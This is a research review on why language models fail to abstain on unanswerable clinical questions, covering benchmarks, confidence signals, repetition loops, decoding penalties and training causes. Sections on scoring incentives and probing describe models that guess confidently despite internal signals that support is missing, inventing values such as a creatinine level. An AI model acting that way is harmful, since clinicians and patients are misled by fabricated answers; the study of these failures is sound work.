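Qwen3-0.6B abstained on 298 intact questions and 292 incomplete ones. A test with only the incomplete questions would have ranked it as more cautious than Qwen3-14B, even though removing the fact did not make it abstain more often. The model is very weak. Without the extra option, it got 26% of the intact five-option questions right, where guessing would get 20%. The next three Qwen3 models abstained 2 to 4 percentage points more often when the fact was removed. Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B showed larger increases, but Qwen2.5-7B also abstained on most of the questions it could have answered.

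Some of this poor selectivity comes from the questions. GPT-4.1 answered 82% of the intact MedQA questions correctly, and 69% after the key fact was removed and it had no option to abstain. Either the remaining details were often enough, or the model remembered the originals, which are public. The prompt also told every model that exactly one option was correct and asked it to make its best effort. That discourages abstention and may be why the four closed GPT models never abstained in any condition.

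Human annotators reviewed 49 of the incomplete questions that also had responses from Qwen models, and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues report a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%, and infer that the models rarely abstain without need. But abstaining on every question would have given a precision of 78%. Seven abstentions are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give no evidence that the models were more likely to abstain when they should.

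Worked examples seemed to help. With four in the prompt, Qwen3-8B abstained on 4.8% of the intact questions and 24.8% of the incomplete ones. But only the examples for the incomplete questions came from a pool in which "Abstain" was sometimes the correct answer. The model may have been copying the examples, as LLaMA 4 Scout seems to have done on RadQA.

Giving models an option to abstain can also make them abstain needlessly, depending on the kind of question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions that three models mostly answered well without it. On true-or-false logic questions, the models then chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On multiple-choice questions, including MedQA, little changed. The models scored at least 83% on MedQA without the option, so this result is weak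 evidence about how weak models such as Qwen3-0.6B would respond.

### Whether any confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones

If models don't abstain reliably, software could withhold their least confident answers. This works only if confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

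Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared several signals in ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven health specialties. The best was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. They sampled ten responses per question, grouped them by the option chosen, and computed

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of responses that chose option *k*. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and eight answers of B with two of C give 0.50. The higher the entropy, the less confident the model.

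The table shows AUROC on the six more common specialties for two open models that write out their reasoning.

| Signal | Responses needed | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 |
| Features of the written reasoning | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 |

Testoni and Calixto used a simple regression to calculate a confidence score from the length of the reasoning, the number of questions the model asked itself and the number of times it wrote "Wait". Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers in both models. This method takes much less computation than semantic entropy, but the regression requires training on questions with known answers. They also had models reread their own answers and state how certain they were. This worked better in larger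 models, but semantic entropy performed better overall.

A signal can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In a run at temperature 1, Llama-3.2-3B got 42% of the questions right, yet its semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.868, about the same as Llama-3.1-70B's. The smaller model's calibration error was more than twice as large (0.101 against 0.040). For deciding which answers to withhold, the ranking matters more, because a hospital can rescale the confidence values after testing the model on its own questions. Rescaling can't fix a poor ranking such as Mistral-7B's, which had an AUROC of 0.665.

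The signal also varied by subject. For GPT-4.1, one of three closed models that Testoni and Calixto tested separately, AUROC was about 0.95 in clinical psychology and 0.50 in speech-language pathology. GPT-4.1 answered only 31% of the speech-language questions correctly, and every other model did about as badly, so the answer key may be wrong. If the key is right, the signal was no better than chance in the subject where it would have been most useful.

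Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a single answer. Developers use questions with known answers to choose a threshold so that the set should contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time. A large set indicates uncertainty. In Testoni and Calixto's test, the sets contained the right answer 93.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1-70B but only 85.5% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B.

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty by set size, and concluded that offering an abstention option raises it far more than removing a key fact does. Part of that increase comes from adding an option, because a set drawn from six options can be larger than one drawn from five. For Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, removing the fact had the larger effect, increasing the average set from 2.30 options to 2.75, compared with 2.64 when the abstention option was added. A more basic problem is that the 90%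 target assumes the right answer is among the options, and no set can contain an answer that a researcher has deleted.

Semantic entropy has a similar limitation. Every question in Testoni and Calixto's test had a right answer on the list, so they measured how well semantic entropy detects mistakes, not how well it detects unanswerable questions. If a model invented a different creatinine value in each response, its entropy would be high and software could catch it, but if it copied "1.4" from the width of the cyst all ten times, its entropy would be zero and the software would miss the error.

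## Refusals that turn into rambling or repetition

In free text, a model may correctly abstain in its first sentence and then keep writing at length. Nobody seems to have measured how often open models do this after an unanswerable clinical question. Researchers understand the mechanics fairly well, though, and several medical studies have counted similar failures in exam answers, report summaries and diagnoses.

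The table separates four forms, using the constructed ultrasound report and the question about creatinine.

| Form | Example | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, then an answer | "The report contains no creatinine value. With normal kidneys, it is probably about 0.9 mg/dL." | Yes, because the number is invented |
| Abstention, then unrelated medical text | The correct sentence, then a definition of creatinine and advice to repeat the scan in six months | Yes, where the report does not support the added text |
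| Loop | The correct sentence 200 times | No, because every copy is true |
| Reasoning that never reaches a response | "Let me check the report again. It gives the kidney lengths. Wait, maybe..." until the token limit | Not by itself, because the user receives no claim |

The first form opens with an abstention but is still a false answer. A search for refusal phrases would miss it, and the lenient AbstentionBench judge might too. In the second form, the definition is harmless but the advice is an unsupported recommendation about a particular patient. If the model listed the kidney lengths instead, the extra text would be irrelevant but not a hallucination.

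In the last two forms, the model fails to stop. A loop becomes a hallucination only if the repeated content is false. For example, in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to list the 88 constellations, and one response gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. They call this a soft loop, because the numbering continues while the content stays the same.

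### How one extra sentence becomes a loop

Suppose a model has just written "The report contains no creatinine value." and only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next: the end-of-sequence token, "The", which starts the same sentence again, and "Creatinine", which starts an explanation. Suppose also that after "The" the model always repeats the whole sentence. The probabilities below are made up, but the repeated sentence becomes more likely with each copy, as it does in real models.

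| Copies written so far | End token | "The" (repeat) | "Creatinine" (explain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 4 or more | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

With greedy decoding, this model always stops after the first sentence because the end token is the most probable next token at that point. If a training fault lowered the end token's probability after the first sentence from 0.45 to 0.20, and the other two tokens gained in proportion, "The" would have 0.44 and "Creatinine" 0.36, so greedy decoding would pick "The". After the second copy of the sentence and every later one, "The" is already the most probable token, so the model would repeat the sentence until it reached the output limit.

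With sampling and without the fault, 45% of responses stop after the first sentence, 25% move straight on to an explanation, and the other 30% repeat the sentence. The chance of reaching four copies is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or about one response in seven. These responses add an average of 11.5 copies before leaving the loop.

A response that moves on to an explanation can ramble because each sentence makes a related one more likely. After a sentence defining creatinine, the text resembles the opening of an encyclopedia article, so a sentence about normal ranges becomes a likely continuation. That sentence in turn makes one about kidney disease more likely. The decoding procedure doesn't track whether the question has been dealt with, so the response continues until the end token is selected.

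Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, give the general formula for loops. If the text already contains *k* copies, then

P(at least *m* more copies) = *Q*ₖ × *Q*ₖ₊₁ × … × *Q*ₖ₊ₘ₋₁

where *Q*ⱼ is the probability of completing another copy after *j* copies. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the copy.

Many developers recommend a setting called top-p, which can prevent the model from choosing the end token. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and discards the rest. In the example, "The" has a probability of 0.92 after four copies, so the software keeps only that token and discards the end token, which has a probability of 0.06. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They prove that, for any top-p threshold above 0.5, a position locks exactly when the repeated token's probability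 reaches the threshold. Greedy decoding locks as soon as the repeated token becomes the most probable one, while sampling from all the tokens never locks.

To test whether real models reach that point, the researchers gave eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, texts that repeated a sentence or other short passage up to 200 times. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 repetitions for every token to reach a probability of 0.9 in half of the sentences. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages stayed locked through the last ten repetitions. Because the texts already contained the repetition, these results show how hard it is for a model to leave a loop, but not how often it enters one.

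Chen and Wang also let models write freely with the developers' recommended settings. Requests for ordinary prose produced loops in 0% of Qwen3-4B's responses and 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Requests for structured output, such as tables, lists and machine-readable records, produced loops in 21% and 16%, respectively. A hospital that requires a machine-readable reply may therefore see more loops than one that accepts a sentence. However, these prompts asked for long outputs, and an abstention needs only one short record.

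A response that is not locked into a loop may still fail to leave it before the token limit. At a temperature of 0.6 without top-p, 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured responses looped until the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 under the recommended settings.

The cause of looping is less settled. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation. One attributes looping to repetition in the training text, and the other to the trained network, especially induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. The two may be connected, since repetition in the training text also affects how induction heads form.

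### Why the end token loses

Using the end-of-sequence token as padding is a common training shortcut that can prevent a model from learning to stop. Padding tokens fill out the shorter examples in a batch so that all have the same length, and the training software ignores them. With this shortcut, it also ignores the real end-of-sequence token after each response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) warns that models trained this way often don't stop writing, and *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids the shortcut for the same reason. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model could easily introduce this fault.

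Training on long examples can also make a model less likely to produce the end token. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes how image-captioning models trained on longer captions often keep writing after they have covered everything relevant. Medical training on long explanations could plausibly make models continue past a short abstention in the same way, but that study did not test this.

A model that has learned to stop can still run on if the chat template or stopping token is wrong. The model may emit its end marker while the software checks for a different one. Generation then continues past the end of the response, where the most likely text is a new user message followed by a reply to it.

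*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 91 exam questions about children's hormone disorders. One of them, Diabetica-o1, often began coherently and then drifted into invented dialogues between a user and an assistant, sometimes with new exam questions. Depending on the prompt, only 12 or 13 of its responses were fully interpretable, and 34 or 45 broke off before the end.

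The paper does not identify the cause, but its settings list one end-token number, 128009, for all six models, which come from three families with different vocabularies. That number marks the end of a turn in Llama 3, but Diabetica-o1 descends from Qwen2. A mismatch would explain the invented dialogues, though it can't be the whole explanation, because Diabetica-7B also descends from Qwen2 and mostly gave orderly answers.

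Smaller models loop more, at least when they write out long reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models competition mathematics problems at low temperature. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%.

The effect of quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller graphics card, is harder to establish. The rounding slightly changes every token's score, which could matter when the end token and another token have nearly equal scores. D'Amario and colleagues ran the same weights and prompts with greedy decoding on two graphics cards with different software versions, and the models chose a different answer to between 25% and 55% of the questions. This shows how sensitive models can be to small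 numerical differences, but it was not a test of quantization. Chen and Wang used quantized models for their free-writing tests without comparing them with the originals. The nearest evidence on compression comes from *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies models pruned by removing some of their weights. Once a loop forms in such a model, the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly approach 1.

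A nearly full context window may also make a refusal turn into rambling or repetition. The window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle, including the prompt and the response. If a long record fills most of it, the software may cut off part of the prompt, possibly the instruction to abstain, or the response may run out of space.

*Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models in January 2024 on 300 Chinese reports, 100 of each of three kinds. The models had to write each report's Impression section from its Findings section. The table shows how often HuatuoGPT-7B, a medical model, produced repeated text.

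| Type of report | No example in the prompt | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4% | 18% | 19% |
| Ultrasound | 3% | 28% | 25% |
| PET-CT | 28% | 35% | Too long to test |

Repetition was most common with PET-CT reports, which had the longest prompts, and it increased when the researchers added examples. Length can't be the only cause, because Baichuan-13B, an open general model with the same 4,096-token window, never repeated itself, and neither did the five closed models. Adding a worked example is a common way to encourage abstention, but with an older or smaller model it could increase repetition.

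### What medical studies have counted

Some models produce unusable output even in multiple-choice exams. *PeruMedQA* (Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo et al., 2025) tested ten open medical models on 8,380 questions from Peruvian specialty exams and asked for a single letter. Meditron-7b gave no valid letter in 66.37% of its responses, compared with 0.02% for MedGemma-27B and zero for OpenBioLLM-70B. Meditron-7b is a pretrained model without instruction tuning, which probably explains much of the difference.

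The paper calls all these invalid responses hallucinations, including explanations without a letter and letters that were not among the options. Under the definition used for records, most are failures to follow the format. A model can also follow the format and still fail to abstain. MedGemma-4B gave an invalid response to only 0.14% of the Peruvian questions, but it gave false answers to 90% of the unanswerable questions in MedLoCoMo.

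Two older models sometimes gave no clear answer in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024), which also asked for a single letter and counted every response without a clear choice as a non-response. With two examples in the prompt instead of none, the non-response rate rose from 5.9% to 13.1% for Llama-2-70B-chat and from 18.7% to 30.2% for PMC-LLaMA-13B, a medical model. One of PMC-LLaMA's responses was "3 OPTION IS CORRECT." Another began a new case about a 26-year-old woman with a missed period. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that the models' short context windows caused the increase.

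These non-responses should not count as good abstentions, because they include nonsense and responses with several answers as well as refusals. Llama-2-70B-chat guessed every time a question referred to a photograph that it had not received.

The ArchEHR-QA study has a closer example. Soni and Demner-Fushman read Llama 4's highest- and lowest-scoring answers to patients' questions about clinical notes. In one answer, Llama 4 wrote that the note gave "no specific order" for taking the medications, although the note contained instructions for gradually reducing a steroid. The answer also repeated much of the patient's question. It combined a needless abstention with irrelevant text, but one case does not show how often this happens.

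Some studies have probably discarded evidence of rambling. Hu and colleagues found that models usually added explanations or advice about future examinations, and removed this text by hand before scoring the summaries. D'Amario and colleagues scored the first part of Diabetica-o1's responses and ignored the unrelated text that followed. Both choices make sense for measuring accuracy, but the resulting scores do not penalise rambling.

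The error categories in three other papers also don't separate out correct abstentions that continue for too long. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* sorts mistakes about pathology reports by content, such as a lymph-node status that the report never gave. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* treats inconsistent and missing outputs as separate errors. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) comes closest, because it uses a language model to check each medical response for excessive repetition.

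*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested whether information about a patient's speech disorder helps models transcribe the patient's words. With that information in the prompt, Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate rose from 2.4% to about 24%, and its longest outputs were eight to ten times the length of the correct transcript. But most refusals were responses to short commands meant for a digital assistant. Even a brief refusal such as "I cannot fulfill this request" is several times longer than a two-word command, so the length ratio does not prove that the refusals rambled.

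To measure the problem directly, researchers would need to ask unanswerable questions in free text, keep the whole response and record whether it ended with the end token or at the token limit.

### Reasoning that runs out of tokens

Models that reason before they respond can fail before they reach the abstention. Software usually hides the reasoning, so the user may see nothing. Pipis and colleagues explain one way this happens. Suppose a model should take a useful next step with probability 1 − *p* and an easy, circular step, such as restating a fact, with probability *p*. If training leaves the model unable to distinguish the useful step from *n* − 1 similar ones, each of these *n* steps gets a probability of (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the useful step has a probability of 0.14 and the circular one 0.30, so greedy decoding picks the circular step and the model repeats itself.

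An unanswerable question might be particularly likely to cause looping, because the model can always easily reread the report instead of taking the useful step of concluding that the value is missing. Pipis and colleagues found that harder problems caused more loops. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. All their problems had answers, however, so it is only a hypothesis that missing information has the same effect.

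Lazaridis and colleagues saw something similar when Gemma 4 tried to recall facts it apparently did not have. With a larger token budget, the 31-billion-parameter model generated thousands of tokens revisiting the title of one television episode. It wrote that it was looping and would start again, then returned to the same title. They call this doom looping. The wording often changes, so a detector of exact repeats can miss it.

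The best medical evidence comes from *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, November 2026), which adapted Gemma 4 31B to diagnose conditions in mothers and children. It tested the model on 434 case descriptions with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. After instruction tuning, 93 cases (21.4%) ended without a usable answer, and after reinforcement learning, 94 did. Nearly all of these responses stopped at the token limit, and none had closed the reasoning section.

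A set of text rules found that 75 of the 94 unfinished responses had already settled on a diagnosis, and 35 of those 75 selected the same diagnosis at least twice near the end. Only 15 of the 340 finished responses did so. In one case, the model wrote "Let's go with gastroschisis" (a defect in a newborn's abdominal wall), then repeatedly checked for other conditions and selected gastroschisis again.

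More tokens would have helped only a little. Of the 102 cases without an answer after 2,000 tokens, eight gained one by 3,000.

The problem was just as common before reinforcement learning, so the lack of a penalty for length or repetition at that stage can't explain how it began. The original Gemma model may have contributed. When Lazaridis and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, it looped in 13 of 64 responses with reasoning on and in one of 64 with it off. Another possible cause is the 1,024-token limit on training examples during instruction tuning. If the software cut longer examples at the limit, some would have lost the marker that closes the reasoning. Adewuyi and colleagues did not test either explanation.

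When the model's first attempt failed to give an answer, software closed the reasoning section, allowed another 512 tokens and asked for a diagnosis in a fixed format. All 94 retries produced a diagnosis. The cases came in pairs, and the retries raised the number of pairs with both diagnoses correct from 98 to 138 out of 217. Without any reasoning, the model got both diagnoses right in 116 pairs.

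This rescue would be risky for questions about a record. Forcing an answer was reasonable in MamaReason because every case had a diagnosis to find. If a model ran out of tokens while looking for a creatinine value that the report did not contain, forcing an answer could turn a harmless failure into an invented value. The required format would at least need a "not stated" option.

### Decoding controls and their costs

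A stop sequence is a piece of text that makes the software end the response. The marker for a new user message is a good choice because it cuts off an invented dialogue before it starts. A full stop would end the creatinine abstention correctly, but it is a poor choice because it would also cut "The report describes no kidney stones and a normal bladder. It does not mention the ureters." after the first sentence, and the reader would not learn that the report leaves out the ureters.

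A cap on output length shortens a loop but does not prevent it. A cap of 50 tokens would limit a short abstention to a few repetitions, but it would also truncate long answers and most written reasoning. It would not prevent the model from inventing a number in the second sentence.

Raising the temperature makes the end token more likely to be sampled. In Chen and Wang's tests, a temperature of 1 without top-p reduced the number of structured responses that looped to the limit from 59 to 24 for Qwen3-4B and from 54 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the share of Llama's responses with at least 90% of the requested items also fell, from 52.8% to 23.1%. Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because small models still wrote much longer reasoning than the larger model whose output they were trained on.

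Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the toy example, subtracting 1 from the score of "The" after four copies would reduce its probability from 0.92 to about 0.81, which is below the top-p threshold, so the model could sample the end token again. After 200 repetitions in a real model, the same penalty may have almost no effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the weakest reinforcement in Chen and Wang's test, a typical repeated token had a probability of about 0.998 by then, and the penalty would lower it only to 0.993.

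According to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a weak repetition penalty leaves loops in place and a strong one degrades formatting and fluency. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.30 damaged even the wording of refusals. "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus" because the model had already used the normal phrase. A penalty can also make stopping harder if it counts tokens in the prompt and the user's message ends with the same marker as the response, because it then lowers that marker's score.

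*Don't Repeat Yourself* presents a more selective method, DRY, which penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that already occurs in the context. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count of matching tokens at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Chen and Wang show that these restarts let some loops through. Across six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between such marks. Short lines and machine-readable records often have marks this close together.

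DRY also makes copying harder, which is a serious drawback for clinical use because a model that quotes a radiology report is also extending a sequence from its context. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Chen and Wang propose replacing DRY's penalty on long matches with one that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. This kept accuracy on the mathematics problems at the normal level and left only one of 1,800 structured responses looping at the limit, but it recovered only about half of what DRY had lost on a strict copying test.

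These penalties all act on repeated wording, so they can miss a model that keeps rephrasing the same thought. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) notes the same weakness in older methods for removing repetition. Even when the repeated words are suppressed, the model may still not stop. Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to choose a different token where a loop would begin. Before training, 181 of 400 responses contained repeated passages. Afterwards none did, but 113 of those 181 still ran to the token limit.

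## Why the models answer when they should decline

A faulty end token or a loop can spoil a refusal after it has begun, but many false answers contain no refusal. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models answer instead of declining. Each of the five below leads to a prediction, and more than one could be right.

| Proposed cause | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model cannot tell that support is missing | Nothing inside the model separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and permission to decline changes little |
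| Scoring rewards guessing | Training for correct answers lowers abstention, and penalties for wrong answers raise it |
| Tuning data rarely contain abstentions | Tuning on answers alone removes abstention, and adding examples restores it |
| Related text invites an answer | Models give more false answers with a nearly relevant context than with none |
| The decoder architecture is to blame | Other architectures with the same training give fewer false answers |

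### Whether the model registers that support is missing

A model might invent a creatinine value because nothing in its computation marks the value as absent from the report. Researchers test this idea on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to its next-token scores. They collect hidden states from answerable and unanswerable questions and train a probe, a small classifier that computes

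P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *h* is the hidden state and the researchers fit *w* and *b*. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden state carries information about answerability, whatever the model goes on to write.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) probed three instruction-tuned models on three sets of general questions with supplied passages, using the hidden state from which each model produces the first token of its response. The table gives their results for OPT-IML, the only decoder model of the three. F1, from 0 to 100, measures how well each method identifies the unanswerable questions. The second column, calculated from the test set sizes, gives the F1 of a rule that calls every question unanswerable.

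| Question set | Always "unanswerable" | OPT-IML, ordinary prompt | OPT-IML, prompt with a hint | Probe, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.7 | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Natural Questions | 81.6 | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| MuSiQue | 57.4 | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

The probe did far better than the model's own responses on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, and clearly better than the trivial rule. The Natural Questions score is less impressive than it looks, because 69% of those test questions have no answer.

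The hint told the model what to do if a question was unanswerable. With the hint and no training, OPT-IML's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 nearly doubled, which is hard to explain if the model could not detect missing support. But the hint also lowered word-overlap scores on answerable questions, by 8.3% on average across the models.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether Flan-UL2 uses the information about answerability in its hidden states, Slobodkin and colleagues altered those states so that no linear classifier could recover it. The model's F1 for unanswerable questions on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions it answered exactly fell much less, from 87.1% to 82.0%. The model therefore seems to have been using the information, though too weakly to decline reliably.

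They also used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate responses and normally returns the most probable one. When they counted a response as an abstention if any of Flan-UL2's three candidates was one, F1 rose from 50.1 to 65.4. The additional abstentions came from cases where the model had generated an abstention but ranked an answer above it.

A newer paper, *You Only Pass Once* (Luo and He, 2026), tested the signal on Qwen2.5-7B, a model that a hospital could plausibly run. Luo and He averaged the model's hidden states separately for contexts that contained the answer and contexts that did not, then subtracted one average from the other. Using the resulting direction to decide whether to answer gave an accuracy of 0.83. On a dataset not used to fit the direction, accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points on average, and the method still outperformed asking the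 model whether its context was sufficient.

Reasoning models show a similar gap. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked necessary information or were flawed in other ways. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. The models did so for 16.9% (an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) to 54.2% (Qwen3-14B) of the unsolvable problems. Yet by the end of the reasoning, probes on most of the models could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy.

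The failures resemble those on clinical questions. In one case, the problem did not give a shipping charge that the model needed, so the model supplied $9.99 and calculated an answer. In others, the model kept reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit. When Liu and colleagues interrupted such responses and asked for an immediate answer, the model abstained at some point in more than half of the cases.

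These tests cannot establish that the models "err knowingly." The probe averaged its predictions over all the reasoning so far, and by the end a model may already have written that something is missing. The probe could then be detecting the model's own words. A further test asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

A probe can also succeed by recognising the style of unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on SelfAware, a set of general questions without supplied passages. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a simple classifier using only the words of the question, and no language model, reached 0.87. On another set of questions, a probe trained on SelfAware for one small Gemma model reached only 0.76. Clinical tests can have the same flaw, since filters based on short word sequences caught most of the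 original unanswerable questions in EHRSQL.

Luo and He's result is harder to dismiss in this way because their direction worked across datasets. But Slobodkin and colleagues used general text and Liu and colleagues used mathematics, a limitation that *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also points out. Radiology reports may be more difficult than either. The model may well detect that an ultrasound report has no creatinine value and still miss the difference between pleural and interstitial fluid, which two physicians disagreed about on RadQA.

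Even a genuine signal may not be enough to correct the response. Researchers can steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its hidden states as it writes. Confident errors are the ones a clinician would most want to stop. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that steering strong enough to affect a Llama model's confident errors raised abstention on them by 40 percentage points, but also by 33 points on questions the model had answered correctly.

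### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

If a model does register that an answer is doubtful, it may still answer because its training made guessing pay. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, set out this argument with a simple calculation. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

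*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Most tests set *c* to 0. The expected score is then *p*, so any guess with some chance of success beats an abstention. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. Guessing then pays only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

Without a penalty, a guess with *p* = 0.25 earns 0.25 points on average, so a model that guessed on 100 such questions would score about 25 and one that abstained would score 0. With *t* = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, so the expected score per guess falls to 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and the guessing model would score about −50. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9 points, which might suit questions about drug doses better.

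Developers have little reason to reward abstention if it lowers their models' published scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains why a model has a guess to offer. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. For such facts, the paper proves that a pretrained model whose probabilities fit the text well should have an error rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times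 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

A patient's creatinine is an even clearer example of a fact that a model cannot infer from patterns, because the value normally does not appear in the training text at all. The model can still learn the range of ordinary values, which is enough to make 1.1 mg/dL a likely continuation.

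The guessing argument does not fit tests like RadQA directly, however. It assumes that each question has a correct answer that a guess might hit. On a question labelled unanswerable, RadQA gives an answer 0 and an abstention 1. Let *u* be the probability that a question has no answer and *s* the score that the model expects if it does. Abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*s*, so abstaining is better when

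*u* > *s* / (1 + *s*)

The threshold is 0.43 when *s* = 0.75, which is close to the average score of the answers that Sinha and McDonald's models kept after seeing an unanswerable example. A model maximising its RadQA score would therefore abstain even on many questions that it estimated were slightly more likely than not to have an answer. If scoring causes false answers about records, the models must have learned to guess on other tasks and carried that over.

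The best evidence for the argument that training encourages guessing comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these versions and found that abstention fell after the last stage, in which reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and compliance with checkable instructions. This drop is consistent with the argument, but one family of models cannot show how general the effect is.

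In preference training, a model learns from people's or other models' choices between two responses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this also rewards confident invention, because human judges often prefer fluent answers to hedged ones. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu's abstention tended to improve through instruction tuning and preference training in most of their categories. The preferred responses in the training data may have included good abstentions, or judges may penalise hedging less than *Fundamental Limits* assumes.

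Telling models about a penalty does not remove their tendency to answer either. In the exam test described earlier, models often chose an invalid option even when told it would lose them a point. This suggests that a hospital can't correct the incentive to answer simply by describing a new one in the prompt. The result doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who want benchmarks to change so that developers train models to abstain.

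### What the tuning examples leave out

A model could also fail to decline because it has seen few examples of declining. If nearly every response in its instruction-tuning data is an answer, the model learns to answer. The same goes for reasoning training, which relies heavily on problems whose answers software can check.

The Tülu comparison supports this explanation for underspecified questions, the kind that matters most here. Kirichenko and colleagues call a question underspecified when its context lacks a detail needed to answer it. Abstention on these questions dropped sharply during instruction tuning, even though it improved on most other kinds. They suspect that the tuning data contained few such prompts, but they did not test this by adding some and retraining.

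They also compared two reasoning models, a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 (based on Qwen 2.5 32B), each with the instruction-tuned model it was built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had made the models more accurate. Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

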